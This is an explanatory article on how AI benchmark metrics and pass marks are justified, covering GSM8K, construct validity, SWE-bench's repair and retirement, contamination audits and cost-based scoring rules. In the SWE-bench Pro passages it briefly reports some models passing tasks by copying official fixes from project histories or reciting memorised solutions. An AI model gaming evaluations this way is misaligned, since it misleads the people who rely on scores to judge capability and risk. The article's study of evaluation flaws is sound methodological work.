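# Justifying the evaluation metrics and success criteria used to judge AI systems

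## What has to be justified when an AI system is given a score?

People evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system by running it on a set of tasks and turning its output into a number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Each task is an *item*, and the scoring rule is the *metric*. The *success criterion*, or pass mark, is the result at which people declare that a system has succeeded or has reached some level of danger. Most systems tested this way today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text.

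Many people rely on AI systems' scores, for different purposes. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) includes among them engineers looking for a model's errors, buyers choosing between models, operators and regulators deciding whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on the field. The same score can support an engineer's conclusion well but a regulator's poorly, so anyone who proposes a metric or a pass mark must justify it for the conclusion being drawn.

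Benchmarking grew out of a funding problem. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid for much of the early work on AI, and researchers promised machines that would translate languages or recognise objects within a few years. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) recounts how DARPA, after budget cuts and disappointments, adopted the *common task framework* in the late 1980s. The framework combined a narrowly defined problem, public data for building a solution, and a test on data that competitors had not seen. Officials could then check whether anyone was making progress on that problem, but researchers now use benchmark scores to support much larger claims.

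### From an ability to a claim

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, illustrates how many decisions lie behind a single score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to diagnose where language models fail at multi-step mathematical reasoning. Such reasoning is a *construct*, an ability or property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to show how a construct (which it calls a phenomenon) differs from the task and metric used to measure it. The review defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct.

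Naming the construct already involves a choice. Branford and Kraft, drawing on work by Wallach and colleagues, distinguish the background concept (the range of meanings people attach to a phrase) from the systematised concept (one definition fixed for one purpose). A software engineer who asks about a model's mathematical ability may want to know how accurate it will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking, and one test may not serve both purposes.

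The task and the items also have to be justified. Cobbe and colleagues chose word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and hired people to write them instead of gathering them from the web. They avoided problems built on a common template. They estimated from the workers' agreement on the answers that fewer than 2% of the problems contained a serious error. They also set the difficulty so that the problems would be hard but not impossible for the largest models of 2021. They put about 7,500 problems in a training set and 1,000 in the test set.

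GSM8K is scored by exact match on the final answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which includes GSM8K in a much broader set of tests, reproduces a typical problem, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must work out how many she sells in all. An answer of 72 earns a point and any other answer earns nothing, regardless of the working. A model that sets the problem up correctly but gets the last addition wrong scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. Cobbe and colleagues also acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes produces the right number.

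A score also depends on the *harness* (or scaffold), the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Cobbe and colleagues attached a calculator that worked out any sum the model marked for it. They also had models write 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and returned the one that a second, specially trained model rated highest. Selecting answers this way raised performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

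People who use GSM8K have set different pass marks. *TinyGSM* (2023), a project on teaching mathematics to small models, aimed for 80%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, required 100% on a cleaned version because they had in mind uses such as healthcare and finance, where a single error can have serious consequences. Both pass marks may be reasonable, but for different claims. The claim is the last thing that has to be justified, and a sentence like "this model can reason mathematically" goes well beyond a count of answers that match the answer key.

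### What the number supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from score to claim as a small formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement made on a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) and A together imply I. Without A, little follows from M(F) except that these models gave these answers to these items on that occasion.

Even the most modest inference needs assumptions. Suppose a model gets 5% of the GSM8K test items wrong, and somebody infers that it would get about 5% of fresh items of the same kind wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this *generalisation*. The observed share is the *empirical error*:

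R̂(f) = (1/|Dₑ|) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, Dₑ the evaluation data, xᵢ an item, f(xᵢ) the model's answer to it and yᵢ the official answer. The metric ℓ assigns an error to each item, and the formula averages those errors over all the items. On GSM8K, ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, so a model with 95% of its answers right has an empirical error of 0.05. The quantity of interest is the *expected error*:

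R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This is the model's average error over the whole population of items from which the test items came.

Three conditions together justify treating R̂(f) as an estimate of R(f):

- The evaluation data are independent of the model.
- The items are statistically independent draws from a single distribution.
- There are enough items for the average to settle down.

These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, some dependence between the model and the test data is tolerable, but it can greatly increase the margin of error.

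The usual threat to independence is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, which may let the model recall an answer instead of working it out. GSM8K is exposed to this because anyone can download it. The requirement of a single distribution is harder to define, because somebody has to decide which distribution it is. For GSM8K, it is at best the problems that the same workers would have kept writing under the same instructions, a much narrower range than school mathematics. The number of items is the easiest condition to check. With 1,000 items and a score of 95%, the standard formula for a proportion gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a model at 95% and another at 96% may be equally good.

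None of this corrects for errors in the answer key. If yᵢ is wrong, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model matches the wrong answer. Vendrow and colleagues examined 300 GSM8K problems, removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. That is 9% of the problems, although their introduction gives 5%, and both figures are well above the original estimate of under 2%. In one of the removed problems, a farmer has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. Yet the average model in their comparison missed only about 10 of the original 300, so models often matched the official answer to a faulty question. They may have inferred what the writer meant or seen the answers in training, and the score would be the same in either case.

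Larger claims require further steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from one benchmark to other benchmarks of the same task *extrapolation*, which requires that results hold when the data, the problems and the metric change. They call the step to the task itself *conceptualisation*, which requires that the benchmark capture what is essential to the task, that the data cover the task, and that the metric reflect what it means to do the task well.

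*TinyGSM* shows why it helps to keep these steps apart. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Training on them raised the GSM8K test score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from 44.6% to 68.2%. This kind of training need not include any test items, so the improvement may well generalise to other GSM8K-like problems. But a rise of 24 points does not show whether the model got better at reasoning in steps or only at this family of problems. This worry is a case of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

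Vendrow and colleagues found a case where a very good average hid a specific failure. One version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 5 errors (under 2%) on the 274 GSM8K problems that remained after cleaning. But it sometimes rounded up after a division when the answer was already a whole number. Given 4,422 students and buses with 6 seats, it worked out 737 buses and then answered 738. When the researchers created more problems of this sort with prime numbers as answers, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time.

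In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model trained in the ordinary way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. By early 2025 leading models solved about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting the score. GSM8K had become *saturated*, meaning that leading systems scored so high that it no longer separated them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the spread among the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks with the expected noise, and found high or very high saturation on 29. They do not regard saturation as bad in itself, since models may simply have mastered the task. But scores also bunch together when a test is too small or too coarse to register real differences, so bunched scores alone are not enough to show that models have mastered the task.

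### Validity as a property of the test or of the argument

Psychologists met these problems long ago with tests of intelligence and personality, and they still disagree about what validity is. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This makes validity a fact about the test. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, instead applies validity to the conclusions people draw from the scores. Validating those conclusions means setting out every inference and assumption that leads to them from the responses, and judging how plausible they are. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* traces much of the confusion in the field to this double meaning, and adds that an interpretation can be justifiable in Kane's sense without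 involving measurement at all.

Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, GSM8K measures multi-step mathematical reasoning in a language model only if that reasoning exists in the model and more of it produces higher scores. Kane's approach lets a researcher defend a smaller claim first, say about word problems of this type, and leave open what goes on inside the model. But anyone who claims that GSM8K measures reasoning must still list "reasoning produces the scores" among the assumptions and defend it like the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, because one defines validity and the other explains how to establish it, and they work with Kane's.

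If validity belongs to the interpretation, the same score can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, and no general certificate for a benchmark will do. Someone has to state the claim and argue for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take over a procedure from educational testing:

1. Define the intended inference, including the construct and the scope.
2. Specify the conditions under which the inference is valid.
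3. Provide evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

The claim that a model with 95% on GSM8K can do grade-school mathematics holds only if the answer key is right, the model had not seen the test items, a correct final answer indicates correct working, and word problems cover enough of the subject. The problems were written with care, which supports the claim, but the faulty items and the rounding error weaken it. This leaves a narrower claim, that the 24 models Vendrow and colleagues tested, current in January 2025, made between 1 and 19 errors on 274 well-posed problems of this kind. The narrowing matters because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, a long inference can fail at one step even if all the others hold.

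Conclusions drawn from low scores need justifying too. In 2017 sociologists ran the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams used a survey of more than 4,200 families to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. The best score for any outcome among the 160 models submitted was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The low scores may be due to the survey rather than to lives being unpredictable. It had 12,942 variables, three times as many as there were families, and later interviews turned up influences it hadn't recorded, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data typically available will very likely be poor.

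### Three kinds of reason

The reasons that people give for a metric or a pass mark fall into three groups: theory, consistency and usefulness.

A reason from *theory* bases the choice on principles, or on an account of what the construct is and how it relates to other abilities. In ImageNet, a long-dominant benchmark for image recognition, each picture has one official label out of 1,000, and a prediction counts as correct if that label is among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka object that a model can guess the right breed of dog, add a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and still be marked correct. They argue that a better metric would allow several correct labels for one picture. Their objection depends on what it means to classify an image, so it can be assessed without running a model.

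*Consistency* means that a measure gives the same result when repeated and agrees with other measures. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the models kept their order. This is a good reason to trust ImageNet's ranking of models, but not its accuracy figures. Consistency doesn't show that a metric measures what it is meant to, since a metric that counted the letters in each answer would also give the same result every time.

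A metric can also be justified by its *usefulness*, that is, by what its scores predict or help to decide. Weather researchers compare forecasting models on a benchmark called WeatherBench, and energy companies use forecasts of sunshine and wind to plan how much fossil-fuel power to keep in reserve. If choosing models by their benchmark scores leads to better plans, that is a reason to use the metric even where there is little theory to support it. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a rule for acting on scores reflect the real costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system. An accurate score does not guarantee any of this. For example, the forecasting model with the lowest average error could be a poor choice for a power company if its errors occur on dark, windless winter days.

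## What reasons do researchers and developers give for their benchmarks?

Benchmark developers usually give some reason for their tests, but seldom a full argument that the scores support the claims based on them. The broadest evidence comes from a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers, all from 2018 or later, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark for language models, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. When the researchers checked the automatic screening by sorting 50 papers by hand, they found that the model had kept eight of the nine papers they would have kept and two they would have dropped.

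An expert then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. The main results were:

- 78.2% of the papers defined the construct they set out to measure.
- 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested construct, such as harmlessness, which different people define differently.
- 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

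As evidence, researchers often pointed to resemblance, for example arguing that tasks taken from real programming work reflect real programming. About a third of the papers (35.2%) compared their results with those on similar benchmarks. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but their detailed counts show that this figure mostly consists of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. Justifications based on usefulness need that kind of comparison, so they are rare.

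These percentages are rougher than their decimal places suggest. Two experts independently answered the questions for a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two experts gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would produce. κ averaged 0.52 over 30 questions, which is moderate agreement. But the experts agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines its construct, which gives a κ of only 0.07 for a question with two possible answers. Agreement was also weak on whether a definition is contested (0.32) and whether the authors assess their own benchmark's validity (0.31). The paper gives no agreement figure for the use of statistics.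 The review is good evidence that gaps in justification are common, but the experts agreed too little on definitions to tell whether 70% or 85% of papers define what they measure.

A missing justification also doesn't prove that a test is bad. The GSM8K paper doesn't analyze the kinds of error that models make, and Bean and colleagues would have liked it to discuss how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general, but they still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. A paper can also offer evidence of validity that turns out to be weak. Because the review covers only conference papers, it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which have been very influential.

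### Why people use rankings they distrust

People who consult benchmarks also have their own reasons for using them. Many see the scores on a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards: five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. The interviewers found them through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal referrals.

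Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight researchers distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough guides. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. Some still found a ranking helpful for narrowing down which models to try. The three who worked on language processing also used rankings because reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the top-ranked models. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations.

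The participants all preferred *arenas*, leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two models' answers, to leaderboards based on fixed tests. One reason was that votes on real users' questions are easier to interpret. One participant said they did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on a well-known benchmark meant. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use.

The study's own counts do not fully support the claim that all eight participants use rankings despite distrusting them. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and only three described using them as a filter. The paper's chart classes only six as sceptics who use rankings anyway. One researcher did all the interviewing and coding, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that eight people are too few to generalise from. The interviews are more useful as a record of participants'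 reasons for using rankings. A researcher who cites a ranking because a reviewer cares about it doesn't need to trust it, so a benchmark can stay in use after its users stop believing it is accurate.

### How SWE-bench grades a program

OpenAI has publicly explained why it adopted, repaired, abandoned and replaced SWE-bench, a test of programming, so we can follow how its reasons changed over time. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On GitHub, an *issue* is a bug report or feature request, and a *pull request* is a proposed change to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and dropped every case where no test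 went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

Grading works as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix.
2. It writes a patch, a set of changes to particular lines of code.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs the project's tests, which the model has not seen.
4. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
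5. Other tests passed both before and after the fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.
6. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

The metric is the percentage of tasks resolved. The average task has about 121 tests, and a model must pass all of them to resolve the task.

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were too hard for current models but had answers that were easy to check. Programming met both conditions, but they thought existing programming tests were too artificial, because most of the problems stood alone and needed only a few lines of code. Fixing a real bug can mean finding a small error among thousands of files. They also valued being able to collect new tasks continually, since a model cannot have memorised the solution to an issue that arose after its training. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best among the models they tested with an ordinary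 search for relevant files, resolving 1.96% of the tasks.

The SWE-bench paper includes one check for memorisation, a comparison of results on tasks from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both, which the paper describes as promising. But even when given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved only 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones. With scores that low, the comparison had little chance of detecting an advantage from memory.

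The argument also depends on an assumption about the tests. Programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, and SWE-bench uses them to judge every possible fix. Jimenez and colleagues counted it as a strength that a model may solve an issue differently from the original programmer, but a test written around the original solution may not allow that. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes is a separate matter.)

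### Why OpenAI made a cleaner version

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that treated the benchmark as one sign of how well a model could act on its own. A test that underestimated models could therefore hide a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists three causes of underestimation: tests that were too specific, issue descriptions that gave too little detail, and software environments that made tests fail regardless of what code the model wrote.

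In one task, a user had noticed that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with exact wording, which the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. Even a model that understood the problem perfectly would have almost no chance of passing.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They rated the problems they found from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three gave a rating of 2 or more. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. These and other faults led OpenAI to remove 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI accepted that the rule would discard some sound tasks in return for more confidence in the rest. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining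 tasks, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour. It named the set SWE-bench Verified and released it with SWE-bench's original makers.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. To check whether the cleaned set simply had a larger share of easy tasks, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need. Scores had risen within the groups, most clearly among the easier tasks. A shift towards quick tasks alone would have left the scores within each group unchanged, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation that it had removed impossible tasks.

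Even after the tasks were cleaned, published scores were not always comparable. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Developers also left out tasks that would not run on their machines. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's description of how it runs the test, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that resolves 75% of 477 tasks would score under 72% on the full set if it failed all the missing ones. That difference of more than three points was often larger than the gap between leading models.

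### Why OpenAI dropped it

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

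They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that did not matter, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a project that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint's pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored *type hints*, notes in the code indicating what kind of value to expect. If a programmer had marked a value `a` as text, the user wanted the diagram to show that. The programmer who fixed this added a helper function named `get_annotation`, a name that the user's request did not mention or require.

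The hidden test file, however, begins by importing `get_annotation`. Suppose a model solves the problem completely but calls its function `read_type_hint`, or puts the same code inside an existing function. The import fails, and Python stops with an error before running any test in the file. The harness then records a failure, although no diagram has been checked. The score for this task therefore depends on guessing a name, while the benchmark is supposed to measure how well models resolve issues.

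In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three problems with one function. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. Faulty tests make tasks hard to pass, so such a sample will contain a higher share of faulty tasks than the benchmark as a whole. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The full figure could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks, but this does not mean that most of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless gave 59.4% as the rate for the whole benchmark.

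Even 82 faulty tasks can seriously distort results when scores are high. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and if those include all 82 faulty ones, they account for 85% of its failures. The same set of tasks can separate weak models from strong ones and still be a poor way to tell which of two strong models is better.

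One of OpenAI's first signs of contamination was that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. On tasks like this, a model that has seen the answer is more likely to pass an overly strict test, so strict tests make the effect of contamination worse.

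OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the official solution and could change its approach as it went. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini, for example, reproduced the changed lines of one fix when given only the task's identifier.

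This is strong evidence that each model had seen some of the material in training, but weaker evidence for OpenAI's larger conclusion that score improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI published an example from each model but did not publish the share of tasks affected or estimate how many points memorization added to the scores.

Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's makers, defended the use of public code in a post on X in June 2026. He rejected the argument that such benchmarks are invalid because models have trained on the answers. Scores start near zero, which he took to show that models do not memorise the answers. The early scores do show that having the code online was not enough for the models of 2023 to pass. They are much weaker evidence about later models, which had more opportunity to learn the tasks and, as OpenAI's examples indicate, could recite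 some of the fixes. But reciting some fixes does not explain a rise from 2% to 80%. Neither side has published the difference in success rate between tasks a model remembers and equally hard tasks it does not, which would settle the dispute.

The benchmark's maintainers had also kept testing new models themselves. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) noted in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that they had just run the current generation of models with one common harness. He valued the results because they did not come from the companies that made the models. Independent testing of this kind makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not fix flaws in the test itself.

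### The replacement and the retraction

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built to avoid many of the same faults. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) objected in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks needed changes to only one or two lines. They excluded trivial changes, and their reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-up companies. The other 858 are secret so that Scale AI can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones.

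To reduce the risk of contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. They reasoned that companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but this is an assumption about how companies behave. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of commercial code, though familiarity with the public projects could also contribute to it.

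Scale AI also dealt with unclear tasks differently from OpenAI, which had removed them. Scale Labs' page *SWE-Bench Pro* criticizes earlier tests for oversimplifying problems, including by removing ambiguous issues. Scale AI instead had people write out the missing requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests expect. A model attempting the pylint task under these rules would have been told to use `get_annotation`. This makes the grading fairer, but as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification, not how well it works out what an unclear request means.

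The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, also moved to the new test, SWE-Bench Pro, because models were nearing the ceiling of the old one. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows that scores still depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 38.3% of the tasks with the plain harness that CAIS uses for every model and 50.7% with OpenAI's own, while OpenAI had reported 54.4%.

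In February OpenAI supported its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro with evidence about contamination. Using the same method it had applied to the Verified set, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI had also objected to the Verified set's tests, but it didn't publish a comparable audit of SWE-bench Pro's tests until July, after the best scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

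OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

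The filter covered every public task, so the 30% is an estimate for the whole public set. The 59.4% from February is not, so we can't tell from the two figures which benchmark is worse. The 30% could also be too low, because no one closely reviewed the tasks that passed the filter.

Two of the four kinds of fault were familiar. Some tests demanded unstated details, and some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced. In the third kind, the description was misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. In the fourth kind, the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

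Models can therefore pass some broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound. A model that resolves 80.3% must then have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the whole set, or at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. Some of these passes could come from tests that check too little, lucky guesses or memorization. Models can also find the official fix in a project's stored history if the harness leaves it accessible, a weakness that CAIS had removed from its own version. A score of 80.3% on this set may reflect both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, which may not cancel out.

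### OpenAI's interest in the outcome

OpenAI competes with other companies on the benchmarks it audits. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores, particularly those of open-source models, so OpenAI might gain from retiring it. But OpenAI's recommended replacement, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, does not fit that motive well. On its leaderboard in January 2026, three Claude models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, took the top places with 39% to 44%, and GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, came fourth with 36.3%.

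By July OpenAI had more to gain from a retraction. According to The Decoder, its programming agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro in the analytics firm Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. When the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro with a different test in June, Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook one of the Claude models. But Artificial Analysis made that change weeks before OpenAI's audit, because some models had been copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the same week OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

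Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit. A response could change how much weight the 30% figure deserves, because the figure depends on judgements about what a competent programmer should infer from a description, and the engineers and OpenAI's agents disagreed on dozens of tasks. Checking the individual faults requires much less trust in OpenAI. For example, anyone can open the pylint test file and see that it imports a function the issue never names.

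## Can the choice of a scoring formula be derived from principles?

In its audits, OpenAI questioned SWE-bench's tasks and tests but not its scoring formula, the percentage of tasks on which a model passes every test. The formula is also a choice, and a bad one can make a useless system look better than a useful one. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. One system answers "no" for everyone. Another finds 8 of the 10 patients and raises 40 false alarms.

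| | Always no | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95.8% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Total cost (miss 100, false alarm 1) | 1,000 | 240 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The detector makes 42 mistakes and "always no" makes only 10, so "always no" comes out ahead. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right, here 8 of 48) with recall (the share of patients found, here 8 of 10):

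F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 16 / (16 + 40 + 2) ≈ 0.28

TP is the number of patients found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The formula leaves out the 950 healthy people whom the detector correctly clears. F1 ranks the detector first, but the clinic can't tell from a score of 0.28 whether the detector is worth having. It can tell from the bottom row, once somebody has judged that missing a patient is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

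### From costs to a threshold

The same two costs determine when the clinic should raise an alarm. Suppose the detector gives a person a probability p of being ill. An alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it costs 1 if the person is healthy. Staying silent has an expected cost of 100p. The alarm is cheaper when

100p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/101 ≈ 0.0099

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed case. The average person in this clinic has a 1% chance of being ill, which is just above the threshold. Raising an alarm for all 1,000 people would therefore cost 990, slightly less than raising no alarms.

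Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, put this in a general form. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The best threshold is then c itself, provided the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30% turn out positive. They call the expected cost of the model's mistakes its *regret*, R, and accuracy is a special case of it:

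Accuracy = 1 − 2R, with c = 1/2

Anyone who picks a model by its accuracy is therefore treating both kinds of error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also had a language model identify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for yes/no predictions, with a share of over 50%.

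The third conference, on healthcare, favoured AUC-ROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For calibrated scores, AUC-ROC is also an average of regret over many thresholds, so it involves assumptions about costs even though its definition doesn't mention them. The model's own scores determine how much weight each threshold gets, so two models compared this way may be judged under different assumptions about how bad it is to miss a cancer. Flores and colleagues accept AUC-ROC for a different kind of decision, in which a hospital has a limited number of beds, not known in advance, and gives them to the patients with the highest scores.

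### Scoring the stated probability

People often have to choose a model before they know the costs, or on behalf of users whose costs differ. They can then score the model's probabilities and let each user set a threshold. The *Brier score* of a single forecast is (y − s)², where s is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states s can expect a score of

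p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on s, and (s − p)² is smallest when s equals p, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

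Accuracy lacks this property. If a forecast counts as correct whenever it falls on the right side of 0.5, our forecaster expects to be right 70% of the time whether she says 0.51, 0.7 or 1. Averaging the probability she gives to the true outcome is worse, because she then expects to score 0.58 if she honestly says 0.7 and 0.70 if she falsely claims certainty by saying 1.

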